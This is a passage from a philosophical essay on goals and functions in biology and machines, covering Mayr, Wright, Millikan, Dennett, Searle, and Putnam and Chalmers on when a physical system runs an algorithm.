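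This is harder to reconcile with what Mayr had said about machines. In 1974 he deliberately worded his definition to include machines as well as organisms, and even loaded dice. The weight in a loaded die is prearranged, and it tends to bring the die to rest on a chosen number. But gravity, the die's shape and the position of the weight determine how it lands, and like the ball, the die has no part that registers anything. The die differs from the ball because a cheat arranged its weight, so the goal looks like the cheat's. The charge of borrowing is correct here, and Mayr's definition admits such borrowed goals through the word "prearranged".

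By 1992 Mayr had changed his mind and called human artifacts "only analogs" of teleonomic systems. Yet in the same article he says that the biologist's programs are strictly equivalent to those of the information theorist, and that the origin of a program is irrelevant to its definition. These claims conflict, because if origin is irrelevant, a torpedo that steers by a stored program is as teleonomic as a thrush. Calling the torpedo only an analog because people built it makes origin matter, and implies that something other than having a program gives the thrush its goal.

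"Program" may only restate that the thrush flies south, not explain why. Mayr admitted that biologists infer the program from the behaviour, and that they knew too little about its molecular basis to say much more than that it is at least partly innate. This recalls Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep by its power to cause sleep. Mayr's definitions are also circular. He defines goal-directed processes by their programs, and in 1992 he defined a program as something that leads a process "toward a goal".

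Part of this complaint is unfair. Nagel had argued that since nobody observes the program, our judgement that a process has a goal must come from somewhere else. Okasha answers that Nagel confused how we find out that a process has a goal with what having a goal consists in. This is like confusing an infection with the fever from which a doctor infers it. Some claims about programs can also be tested. Mayr said that goslings have an "open" program, in which they inherit the urge to follow and learn from early experience what to follow. If so, a gosling that has seen only a person should follow that person, and it does.

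Still, one could report the same discovery by saying that goslings inherit a tendency to follow and learn early whom to follow. The word "program" adds something only if the organism carries out stored instructions, and Okasha doubts that it does. Genes play a crucial part in all the processes Mayr discussed, but the genome reacts to its surroundings, and whether a gene is active often depends on outside triggers. Okasha therefore considers the program view "at best a metaphor". One later revision of Mayr's account draws on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience. Mayr's point that a goal can guide a process from the past is still useful, but biologists have to find out case by case how it does so.

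Nagel also objected that the knee-jerk reflex is as programmed as any behaviour but doesn't seem to have a goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals, such as the closing of the eyelid when something threatens the eye. He suggested that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as the sounds of the heart are irrelevant to how it works. This is a sensible reply, but Mayr no longer relies on programs to tell the two reflexes apart, since both depend on inherited wiring. He separates them by their usefulness, and because he thought that selection shapes programs according to what they achieve, he is really separating them by their history.

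### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The philosopher Larry Wright had already built a theory on history of this kind in 1973, in an article called *Functions*. Twenty years later Godfrey-Smith (1993) credited it with reorienting the whole debate, and thought that much of the work since then had in effect refined Wright's idea, sometimes against the wishes of the people doing the refining. According to Wright, to say that the function of X is Z means that

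- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood and making a thumping noise are both consequences of having a heart. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump, so only pumping is the function. Driving nails and weighing down the toolbox are likewise both consequences of a hammer's being there, but somebody put it there because it drives nails. The "because" refers to natural selection for the heart and to a person's choice for the hammer. The formula mentions neither, so it applies to both without adjustment. It also doesn't require the future to cause anything, since I have a heart because my ancestors' hearts pumped, not because mine will pump tomorrow.

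The formula also explains, as the feedback account could not, why a torpedo that chases a noisemaker has failed. The navy put it in the tube to sink ships. The reason a thing is there can also change, as it does when Dennett's imagined "two-bitser", a coin-operated machine, is moved from one country to another.

*Wright on functions* (Boorse, 1976) describes a case that satisfies both clauses of Wright's formula without being a function. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine. He switches on the laser and notices that the hose has split, but the escaping gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend the hose. The split releases the gas, and it is still there because the gas stopped him from repairing it. Wright's formula therefore implies that the split has the function of releasing gas, which nobody believes.

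Biologists need explanations of why things remain, because selection often just preserves a trait by removing the individuals that lack it. That makes it hard to dismiss the split on the grounds that the leak explains only why it remains, and not how it came about. Bedau's requirement that the effect be good for something would also exclude the split, but it brings back the need for a theory of value.

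Another reply narrows the "because" in Wright's definition. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, requires, roughly, that a thing be a reproduction of earlier things that did Z, and that it exist partly because they did Z. The split in the hose is not a copy of earlier splits, so it has no function. This change also fixes a problem with Wright's wording. A heart malformed from birth never pumps, so it does not meet the condition that it "does Z", even though it is supposed to pump. On Millikan's account, it still has that function because its function comes from what earlier hearts did.

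The drawback is that the heart and the hammer no longer meet quite the same condition, because the first hammer was not a copy of anything. Millikan therefore allows a new device to get its function from whatever produced it, if making such devices is how the producer normally does its own job. The toolmaker's plan is a state of a brain, and brains work as they do because of what earlier brains achieved, so the hammer's function ultimately comes from selection. This answers the regress in the charge of borrowing, where each wish seemed to need another wish behind it, because the chain ends in a history of selection that involves no wishes.

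Boorse also pointed out that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century without having heard of natural selection. That is a good reason not to treat a theory like Millikan's as an account of what Harvey meant, but a weaker reason to reject it as an account of what functions are, because people could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

None of this shows what a process is heading towards. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which rise and sink in the course of a day. According to Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as an experimenter can show with lamps, but the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, since the advantage is more likely to lie in avoiding predators, but the distinction between goal and function still holds. The plankton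 respond to light, but the function of their behaviour depends on the past, because the behaviour exists on account of something that usually goes with light.

### Natural selection as an algorithm

Mayr and Wright's followers both rely on natural selection, Mayr to produce the programs and Wright's followers to supply the history. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argued that natural selection is itself an algorithm, and he listed three features that algorithms share. First, an algorithm is substrate-neutral. It works because of its logical structure, whatever material it is carried out in, so long division gives the same answer in pencil or chalk. Second, its steps are mindless, each simple enough for a machine to perform. Third, it guarantees its result if every step is carried out correctly.

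Suppose a dish holds 100 bacteria and enough food for only that many. Ten of them carry a mutation that improves their sugar receptors, and in the time an ordinary cell leaves two descendants, a cell with the mutation leaves four. After one round there are 40 variants and 180 ordinary cells, so 120 of the 220 must starve. If the same fraction of each type starves, the variants make up about 18 of the 100 survivors.

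Each round doubles the ratio of variants to ordinary cells, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. After *n* rounds, variants make up 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 9) of the cells.

| Round | Variants' share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 7 | 93% |

The procedure seems to have all three marks of an algorithm. A programmer could run it on strings of digits and get the same table. The cells only eat, divide or starve. And as long as the variants leave twice as many descendants as the others, their share has to approach 100 per cent.

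The main objection is that nothing guarantees this in real populations, because starvation is partly a matter of luck. Suppose the mutation begins in one cell instead of ten. That cell leaves four descendants and the other 99 leave 198, so 102 of the 202 cells must die. If they die at random, the chance that all four variants die and the better receptor is lost is 102/202 × 101/201 × 100/200 × 99/199, or about 6 per cent. The risk is much higher for smaller advantages. In a standard model of a large population, where the number of surviving offspring varies at random, a single new variant that leaves 10 per cent more offspring on average still dies out more than 80 per cent of the time.

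Dennett addressed chance with the example of a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people pair off in each round and the loser of each toss drops out, someone is certain to win ten tosses in a row, though nobody can predict who. It is less clear what natural selection guarantees. Variants that leave more descendants than others always become more common, but this is true by arithmetic. The claim that *better-fitted* variants become more common is empirical, and it has many exceptions. Dennett could drop the guarantee and still call natural selection an algorithm with only a small change to his position, since programmers also use procedures that are only very likely to give the right answer.

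A more serious objection is that the three marks exclude very little. A ball rolls into a valley whether it is made of steel or glass, nothing in its descent requires a mind, and with enough friction it always ends up at a low point. Dennett accepted this and was willing to let people treat any process as an algorithm, because he thought only some processes were worth the effort and nobody would bother with the rest. That may be enough to explain how design could arise without a designer, which was his purpose, but a computational account of goals still needs a standard that excludes the ball.

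### Goals for organisms but not for evolution

Biologists who speak of teleonomy usually want to say that organisms pursue goals but evolution does not. Okasha says that Darwinism makes us give up the idea that evolution is heading towards a goal, but that well-adapted organisms can still behave in goal-directed ways. Mayr likewise treats adaptedness as a result we recognise afterwards, not as a goal that anything was seeking. But if Dennett is also right that natural selection runs an algorithm, then running an algorithm is not enough to have a goal.

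Okasha describes a fruit fly that makes it hard to defend the computational account by claiming that evolution has the goal of producing organisms that fit their surroundings. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a variant X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. They make far fewer viable sperm than other males, which does the fly no good, but the trait evolved because it benefits the chromosome. This would be a failure if selection were aiming at well-fitted flies, but nothing in the process has gone wrong. The variant leaves more copies of itself and becomes more common, as in the dish.

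Attributing goals even to organisms needs some care. Biologists often treat a whole animal as an agent whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce. Okasha thinks this is useful because an animal's traits mostly evolved to serve that one end, and he points out that it breaks down when they did not. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but does not serve the ant's survival or reproduction. Anyone predicting the ant's movements should still expect it to climb to the top of the grass, just as one should expect the miswired thermostat to make the room hot.

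The defender could also concede that an algorithm describes natural selection but deny that selection runs one. That would save the account but give up the best-known example of an algorithm in nature. It seems better to ask what sort of algorithm gives a process a goal. Dennett himself observed that evolution may have produced human beings by an algorithm without being an algorithm *for* producing them. Mayr's definition suggests that the "for" might require something to specify the end before the process starts. Nothing in the dish specifies an end in this way. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala describes how reproduction creates new combinations of genes that meet the test of the environment, and calls this "genetic experimentation, so to speak". The "so to speak" is important because a real experiment tests a hypothesis.

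Okasha thinks a similar idea might survive without genetic programs. Perhaps all goal-directed processes arise partly from an inner state that represents the end, whether or not anyone is conscious of it. A system could compare that state with its actual state and then change its actual state. He is not sure that this covers everything biologists want to include. For a tadpole's development to qualify, for example, something in its genome would presumably have to represent the adult frog. If goal-directed processes share no such feature, he would conclude that they are not a natural kind, meaning a class whose members really belong together. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. People also tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so the grouping may reflect our own reaction to these processes.

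That tendency is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it can't fully explain the bacterium, which stops climbing when a chemist blocks its receptors, however purposeful it looked. The harder problem is whether the bacterium meets Okasha's condition. A thermostat clearly does, because it has a setting. The bacterium only compares present sugar with past sugar, and no part of it specifies how much is enough. One could say that its receptors and motors together specify "more sugar", but if the arrangement of a thing's parts is enough to specify an end, then the weight in a loaded die specifies one too.

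## Whether machines borrow their goals and organisms have their own, from 1980

A loaded die tends to land on six because a cheat wanted sixes, and most people would say the goal is the cheat's. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) took the same view of all thermostats and computer programs, however elaborate. He was writing about intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something, as a wish for milk is about milk. According to Searle, people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we readily describe them in words that are literally true only of us. He argued that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

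### Searle on programs and hearts

To support this, Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are a story and questions about it, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands nothing of the story. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

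Some critics answered that a robot would be different, because a camera and limbs would connect its symbols to the world. This reply matters most for goals, since a robot that finds its way to a charging point corrects its course much as a target-seeking torpedo does. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and intends none of the movements. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

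The example is good evidence that nobody inside the robot wants to reach the charging point, but much weaker evidence that the robot isn't heading there. Searle's ignorance doesn't stop the robot from turning when someone carries the charger across the room. A computational account of goals can therefore survive the Chinese room argument if it claims only that a mechanism works towards something, not that the mechanism understands or desires it.

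Searle thought that researchers in artificial intelligence were claiming more. One of them, John McCarthy, had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory is false if it denies this. He added that if thermostats did have beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and the theory could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers. Nagel had objected in much the same way to accounts of goals that apply to the marble in a bowl.

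Searle accepts that a man-made machine could think if engineers gave it a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and he allows that some other chemistry might also work. He does not hold the view, which people often attribute to him, that machines lack purposes of their own because somebody made them. He denies that anything thinks *solely* because it runs the right program, since the same program could run on water pipes. He compares thinking with lactation, because nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. On his view, a manufactured brain could have goals of its own, but running a program would not be enough to give a machine goals, even if nobody had written the program. The comparison with lactation assumes what is in dispute, however. Critics of Searle think that pursuing a goal is more like addition, where simulating the process also carries it out.

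Twelve years later Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, drew a more general distinction between intrinsic features of the world, which exist independently of any observer, and observer-relative features, which exist only relative to observers. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an analysis of Searle's account of technical objects, gives the mass and charge of an electron as examples of intrinsic features. That something is a screwdriver, on the other hand, depends on people who make it or use it to drive screws. (Searle also came to think that computation itself is observer-relative, and that even a wall could count as running a program.)

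Searle applied the distinction to organisms as well. According to *Assigning Function* (2006), which disputes the claim, he regards the heart's pumping of blood as only a causal process, to which observers assign a function. In his view, Darwin removed purpose from biology rather than finding a natural basis for it. The psychologist William James made a similar point in 1890, in a passage that Bauer quotes at length in *Normativity without Artifice* (2007). James wrote that an animal's organs do not aim at survival, although we talk as if survival were a standard for judging its reactions. In other circumstances, the same organs would just as readily destroy the animal. He thought usefulness existed only for an onlooker or for the animal's own intelligence.

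William Harvey seems to have *discovered* what the heart is for, which is a difficulty for Searle's view that functions are relative to observers. Searle can answer that Harvey discovered two intrinsic facts, that the heart moves blood and that life depends on this, and that the rest of the claim about what the heart is for comes from valuing life. Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, describes a functional level in evolutionary explanations, at which biologists specify the selective advantage of a trait, and this is consistent with that answer. The number of descendants a trait helped to leave doesn't depend on observers, but whether leaving descendants counts as success may depend on them. If so, functions are relative to observers but not arbitrary, because once observers care about survival, the causal facts largely determine which functions they assign.

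### The intentional stance

McCarthy's defence of the thermostat was practical. If someone tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is hot, the child learns something true about how the device behaves. Daniel Dennett built a general theory on this kind of usefulness. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to calculate from physics. The second is to assume that the thing will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expecting it to act in a way that would get it what it wants if its beliefs are true. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot calculate what its circuits will do next, but can predict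 that it will take an undefended queen.

For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* observes that critics have attacked, often intemperately, his suggestion that intentionality is rooted in a stance we can choose whether to adopt. The criticism is partly fair, since whether a cat wants a mouse does not seem to be up to us. But Dennett can reply that we choose only whether to *use* the stance, not whether it works. Treating the cat as wanting the mouse lets us predict which side of the sofa it will run to, whereas treating a ball as wanting to reach the valley predicts nothing we couldn't already predict from the slope.

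Nora_Ammann defends Dennett along these lines. She argues that an observer with limited resources has to ignore most of the detail in the world, and that intentions are patterns that let such an observer ignore a great deal and still predict well. Later researchers have tried to measure how much the stance helps in this way. Dennett thought that even an observer who could track every molecule would miss something without goals, though it seems to follow from Ammann's argument that such an observer would have no use for them. For example, one vending machine may test coins by weight and another by their magnetic properties, and a complete physical description of each would not mention that both detect coins.

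### The two-bitser and the survival robot

Even if the intentional stance works equally well on a thermostat and a person, we may still want to know whether the person has something more. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett argued that there is no deeper difference of the kind Searle wanted. Ramana, Steve and John discuss the essay in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*.

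His first example is the "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a disc of the right weight, thickness, diameter and material, the device enters an accepting state. A good metal slug has the same effect, and we call that a mistake. But the same physical laws govern both cases, and nothing in the device marks one of them as wrong. It is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its makers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

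Dennett then imagines that somebody ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. In Panama the device is useful because it accepts quarter-balboas, and an American quarter now counts as a slug. What counts as a mistake has changed, although no part of the device has. Dennett asks how to interpret the first quarter-balboa it accepts. If a local drinks company chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, then it has detected one correctly. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though someone may soon notice how useful it is and put it to work. He doubts that finding a counter inside that still shows more than 1.4 million coins from its years in the United States would help.

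Searle could accept all of this, since he thinks machines have no purposes apart from ours. He disagrees with Dennett when Dennett says the same about people. Dennett imagines a man who has unknowingly moved to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. When one walks past, does the man wrongly believe he sees a horse, or rightly believe he sees a schmorse? Philosophers who believe in original intentionality, meaning intentionality not derived from anything else, insist that one answer must be correct. Dennett thinks there may be no more of a fact about what the man believes than there was about the two-bitser.

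He supports treating people in this way with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule for some four hundred years. The capsule needs protection and a supply of energy. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to build a road through it, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, find its own energy and recognise dangers you never foresaw. It also has to bargain and form alliances, because other sleepers' robots compete for the same supplies. It will set itself projects that take a century, and some of them may be foolish. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

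Dennett points out that the story of a robot that exists to preserve you closely matches Richard Dawkins's description of animals, including humans, as survival machines for their genes. If artefacts have only borrowed purposes, the robot never really plans anything, however well it performs. But by the same reasoning your purposes are borrowed too, because you exist to preserve your genes. Genes cannot design anything, so Dennett traces our purposes back to natural selection, which did the designing but has no foresight and represents nothing. He concludes that human goals are real but derived, just as the robot's are. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he compares natural selection's design without foresight to Alan Turing's insight that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

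The parallel is persuasive, but Dennett relies on two senses of "derived". The sleeper had a purpose before the robot existed and passed it on, whereas natural selection had no purpose to pass on, at least if biologists are right that evolution has no goal. Selection produced our goals as it produced our kidneys, and in that sense we didn't borrow them from anyone. Dennett speaks of what "Mother Nature" had in mind, but if a process that represents nothing can have purposes, it is hard to see why the robot shouldn't have purposes of its own.

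Dennett's example does show that serving someone else's ends is a poor reason to deny that a thing has its own goals. If it were a good reason, we would have no goals of our own either. Most people will reject that conclusion, so they should not use the same reason against robots. A robot that deserts its sleeper, like the miswired thermostat, fails at its function while working towards something its owner never wanted, so its goal can hardly be the owner's.

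This does not refute Searle's own position, because he never relied on who made the robot. He can still say that the robot lacks a brain's causal powers. But he doesn't say which of those powers produce intentionality, so his view gives us no way to test whether a robot built from unfamiliar materials has it.

### Functions without a designer, and swampman

Many philosophers want a position between Searle's and Dennett's, on which machines get their purposes from us but organisms have theirs by nature. Wright's etiological account of function seems to provide one, since natural selection would have preserved hearts because they pump blood even if nobody had ever valued them. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to mental states. A frog snaps its tongue at small moving things and sometimes catches debris. It has this mechanism because its ancestors caught flies with it, so catching debris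 is an error regardless of how anyone interprets the frog's behavior.

Bauer, who defends natural functions, describes how a sceptic could reply. History may separate the heart's pumping from its thumping, but identifying which effects matter to an explanation is not the same as finding purposes. The Moon's gravity explains the tides and its magnetic field doesn't, yet nobody thinks the Moon pulls on the sea in order to make tides. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because hearts are there because they pump, whereas the Moon isn't there because it makes tides. The sceptic's better question is why dying out should count as failure. A lineage that dies out hasn't broken any rule, and if there were a rule, it would have no effect on which lineages survived.

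Another difficulty comes from an example that the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Matter in a swamp accidentally comes together as an exact duplicate of a living man. Swampman walks and talks like the original, and his heart pumps. But his heart was not selected or reproduced from earlier hearts, so on the etiological account it has no function. If he says that the swamp smells terrible, teleosemantics implies that he isn't thinking about the swamp or anything else.

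Some philosophers accept these consequences. They can point out that an account of what functions are need not fit every imaginary case, just as a liquid that looked and tasted like water would not be water if its chemistry were different. But the comparison works only if history determines what counts as a function, as chemistry determines what counts as water. The swampman example puts that in doubt, because a surgeon would restart swampman's heart for the same reasons as anyone else's.

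In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Ramana thinks evolution is a distraction. It explains how wildly improbable arrangements of matter, such as hearts, came to exist, but he wants to know what makes an arrangement have a function. Kennaway, commenting on Nora_Ammann's essay, similarly says that giving an evolutionary account of purpose is like explaining how a car works by going on about how useful cars are.

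But it is hard to replace history with present structure alone. Bauer stresses that a thing may be quite unable to perform its function. One of his examples is the launching apparatus for Samuel Langley's early aircraft, the Aerodrome, which was meant to give the aircraft its initial lift but, by the laws of physics, could not have done so. An account that looks only at what a thing can do has trouble explaining why that was a failure. The etiological account can explain why a malformed heart is a failure, but it has trouble doing the same for swampman's heart. One could look instead at the rest of his body, since even a heart that never pumped would sit among vessels and valves that are useless unless something moves the blood. This approach does little for the Aerodrome, where the apparatus was a launcher mainly because Langley intended it to be one.

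Swampman causes much less trouble for goals than for functions. He sweats when he is hot, looks for water when he is thirsty, and tries another route if someone shuts the door. On any account that ties goals to how a system now works, he has them from the first moment. A defender of computational accounts of goals should therefore be reluctant to answer Searle with the etiological account, because it would protect the organism's functions by making its goals depend on its ancestry.

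### What Rosenberg and Dennett disagree about

Alex Rosenberg goes further than Searle and wants scientists to stop talking about purpose altogether. He and Dennett agree on much in their published letters. Nora_Ammann reports that both hold that the world is causal and in principle explainable, and that both accept natural selection as the source of everything in biology that looks designed. Rosenberg concludes that Darwin explained purpose away. He says that notions such as meaning have "outlived their usefulness", and that anyone who wants to keep them must explain how natural selection turns reasons into causes.

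Dennett replies that natural selection never had to do this, because it never represented any reasons. Bears have a good reason to hibernate, and trees have a good reason to grow tall, to get more sunlight than their neighbours, but no bear or tree represents its reason. In Dennett's words, "Reasons don't have to be representations; representations of reasons do." He calls these unrepresented reasons free-floating rationales, and says they existed for billions of years before anyone could think of them. Language helped human beings begin to represent reasons, and a represented reason can be an ordinary cause. When a doctor tells someone to eat more fruit because it is healthy, the advice changes what the person does. Ammann would allow that some other animals represent reasons to a degree.

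This answers Rosenberg's question about people, but not quite his question about trees. Trees are tall because their taller ancestors caught more light and left more seedlings. Rosenberg can say that the "reason" for their height is only a summary of these causes. Dennett can accept that, since he thinks the summary picks out a real pattern. They seem to disagree mainly about whether a pattern that has no effects of its own belongs in science. Biologists use such patterns all the time. For example, a forester who knows what height is for can predict that a tree growing alone will put less into its trunk than one in a crowded wood.

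Dennett also has to explain why meanings are not arbitrary if nothing intrinsic fixes them. His answer in the letters is what he calls the cryptographer's constraint. It is hard to compose even a small crossword with two different solutions, and far harder to find two equally good but conflicting translations of everything people have ever said. In practice, then, anyone who finds one reasonable way to decode a complex system has found the only one. This can be reconciled with the 1987 essay, where a device could have two readings and no fact to settle which was right, because that device, the two-bitser, has a single accepting state and nothing else for an interpretation to fit. The more a system does, the fewer readings will fit all of it. If that is right, goals become more determinate as behaviour becomes richer, and there may be no answer to whether a bacterium is seeking sugar, food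 or a particular pattern of binding at its receptors.

### Errors and interests

The dispute affects what we can say when something goes wrong. Suppose an experimenter tosses a lead pellet at a frog and the frog swallows it. If the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", the frog has made a mistake. If it means "small dark moving thing", the signal was correct and the error occurred at a later stage. We can always avoid finding an error by widening the meaning to "fly or pellet". Searle thinks that a person's belief can be false whatever observers say, but that a thermostat can go wrong only relative to its users. On the etiological account, the frog can also be wrong whatever observers say, but the account is imprecise about what the signal means, because nearly all the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were food. Dennett accepts that when two interpretations explain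 the frog's behavior equally well, nothing settles which is right.

The question also affects what we might owe to things that cannot feel. Many people think drought is literally bad for a plant, although the plant does not suffer. One explanation is that drought interferes with the functions of the plant's parts. But artefacts have functions too. Basl (2012), in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving Up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, argues that a selection process also grounds the teleology of artefacts, though this process involves the intentions and actions of designers and users and need not involve inheritance. He is willing to speak of the interests of artefacts, but allows that there may be good reasons to discount them or to care only about the interests of organisms. Holm, whose work Basl discusses, worried that an account of his own might give interests even to hurricanes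 and candle flames. Basl considers a natural hurricane a paradigm of something with no function, so the etiological account at least excludes natural hurricanes.

But having functions does not seem to be enough for having interests. Gardeners have bred double roses in which many of the stamens have become extra petals, and some of these roses set little seed as a result. The extra petals are there because people like them, so on the etiological account their function is to please people, but it would be odd to say that they are good for the rose. In the dialogue with Ramana and John, Steve suggests that a thing has a function "for itself" only if it benefits when that function is performed. An animal benefits from the pumping of its heart, whereas the carpenter is the one who benefits from a hammer's pounding.

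That would exclude hammers and thermostats, but the survival robot is harder to exclude. It has to find energy and avoid damage for four centuries, and if it fails, it and everything inside it stop working. Its owner built it to do these things for the owner's sake. But if drought can be bad for a plant that feels nothing, it is difficult to say why running out of energy would be bad for the sleeper but not for the robot.

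## When a physical process runs an algorithm, from 1988

People who disagree about whether the survival robot has goals can agree that it runs programs. Its engineers chose which voltages would stand for which symbols, so there is rarely doubt about which program is running. Nobody made such a choice for a bacterium, so if it runs an algorithm, as the strong form of the algorithmic reply claims, some fact about its chemistry must make that true. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the most obvious kind of fact is not enough, because facts of that kind also hold of an ordinary rock, for any program of a simple type.

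### A rock that runs a traffic light

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next. The simplest take no input. A traffic light on a timer is close to one with three states, going from red to green to amber and back to red. A physical thing seems to run this machine if we can pair its physical states with red, green and amber so that they follow one another in the right order.

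Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument step by step. We can apply it to the traffic light by considering a rock over the six minutes from noon. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. We can call the set of states it passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s6. These sets do not overlap, because no state recurs. If we define "red" as being in s1 or s4, "green" as being in s2 or s5, and "amber" as being in s3 or s6, then for those six minutes green always follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber, so the rock goes through the traffic light's cycle twice.

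| Minute | Rock | Traffic light | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | red | start |
| 12:01 | s2 | green | looking |
| 12:02 | s3 | amber | found |
| 12:03 | s4 | red | found |
| 12:04 | s5 | green | found |
| 12:05 | s6 | amber | found |

The last column pairs the same states with another machine, a search that goes from "start" to "looking" to "found" and stays there. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, because the rock's condition at one moment, together with everything that then acts on it, determines its condition a minute later.

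If this is all it takes to run an algorithm, a computational account of goals is useless. The rock would count as having searched for something and found it. If we relabeled "found" as "gave up", it would also count as having searched and failed during the same six minutes.

Putnam made a weaker claim about machines with inputs. We can't pair a program's inputs with any physical states we like, so a rock doesn't run a thermostat's program. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs runs *every* program that would produce them. That would matter for goals too, because a thermostat's behaviour doesn't always reveal its setting, and then we have to look inside the thermostat.

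Two years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. On the textbook definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and if it is big enough, it is running every other program too. Unlike Putnam, Searle didn't construct the pairing, and he thought a tighter definition could probably block the result.

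He did not think a tighter definition could remove the need for an observer. Being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical feature like mass, so in his view a state computes something only relative to someone who assigns it that role. One of his examples is a nail computing how far to travel from the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood. Nails don't compute this, though it may be useful to describe them that way. Likewise, his word processor simulates a typewriter well, but nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing software. These are good examples of the weak form of the algorithmic reply being mistaken for the strong one. They show that matching an algorithm's pattern is not enough for running it, but they don't rule out that some further condition would be enough.

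### States with parts

Chalmers argues that the rock doesn't run the traffic light's algorithm, because red has to lead to green reliably, not just once. If the sun had come out at 12:01, it would have warmed the rock into some state outside s2, and red would not have led to green. Putnam's proof that each state determines the next assumes that we know what will act on the rock during the following minute, which more or less amounts to stipulating the next state.

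The rules also have to hold for states that don't occur. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing amber, which follows a fault and leads to red. No fault occurs between 12:00 and 12:06, so nothing in the rock corresponds to flashing amber, and there is no reason to think that anything in it would have led to red. The rock therefore matches only one run of the machine, not its full set of rules.

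Two small additions to the rock repair these failures. One is a watch, which ticks through a fixed series of states in any weather, and the other is a dial, which stays at whatever number someone sets. With the dial at 1, we pair the ticks with red, green, amber, red and so on. With the dial at 2, we pair the first tick with flashing amber and the next with red. Every rule now holds, even the one for flashing amber. That state never occurs, but if someone had set the dial to 2 at noon, it would have led to red. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to tell us much about anything, because each does little more than pass through a series of states.

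Adding inputs to the definition excludes the rock with the watch, because the watch ticks the same way whatever happens to it. But a device that has a dial and logs every input it receives still counts as running every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose one program outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. On this definition, a device that only outputs zeros and logs its inputs runs both programs, so it is also testing for primes.

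Chalmers therefore moves to automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value must depend on the other parts and the input in the way the program specifies. This must hold for every combination of values, including those that never arise. In a thermostat, for example, the bend of the strip and the state of the furnace are separate, and we can ask what each would do if the other were different. Nagel's independence condition needed much the same test before it could exclude the marble in the bowl.

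Chalmers's definition still admits some systems that he thinks shouldn't count as running an algorithm. In one example, a system has three parts, and each part records the complete previous contents of all three at every step. Someone could pair these records with the states of any three-part program. No physical system could do this for long, because each part triples in size at every step and would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers nevertheless concedes that his definition needs a further condition, perhaps that every instance of a transition should have the same kind of cause.

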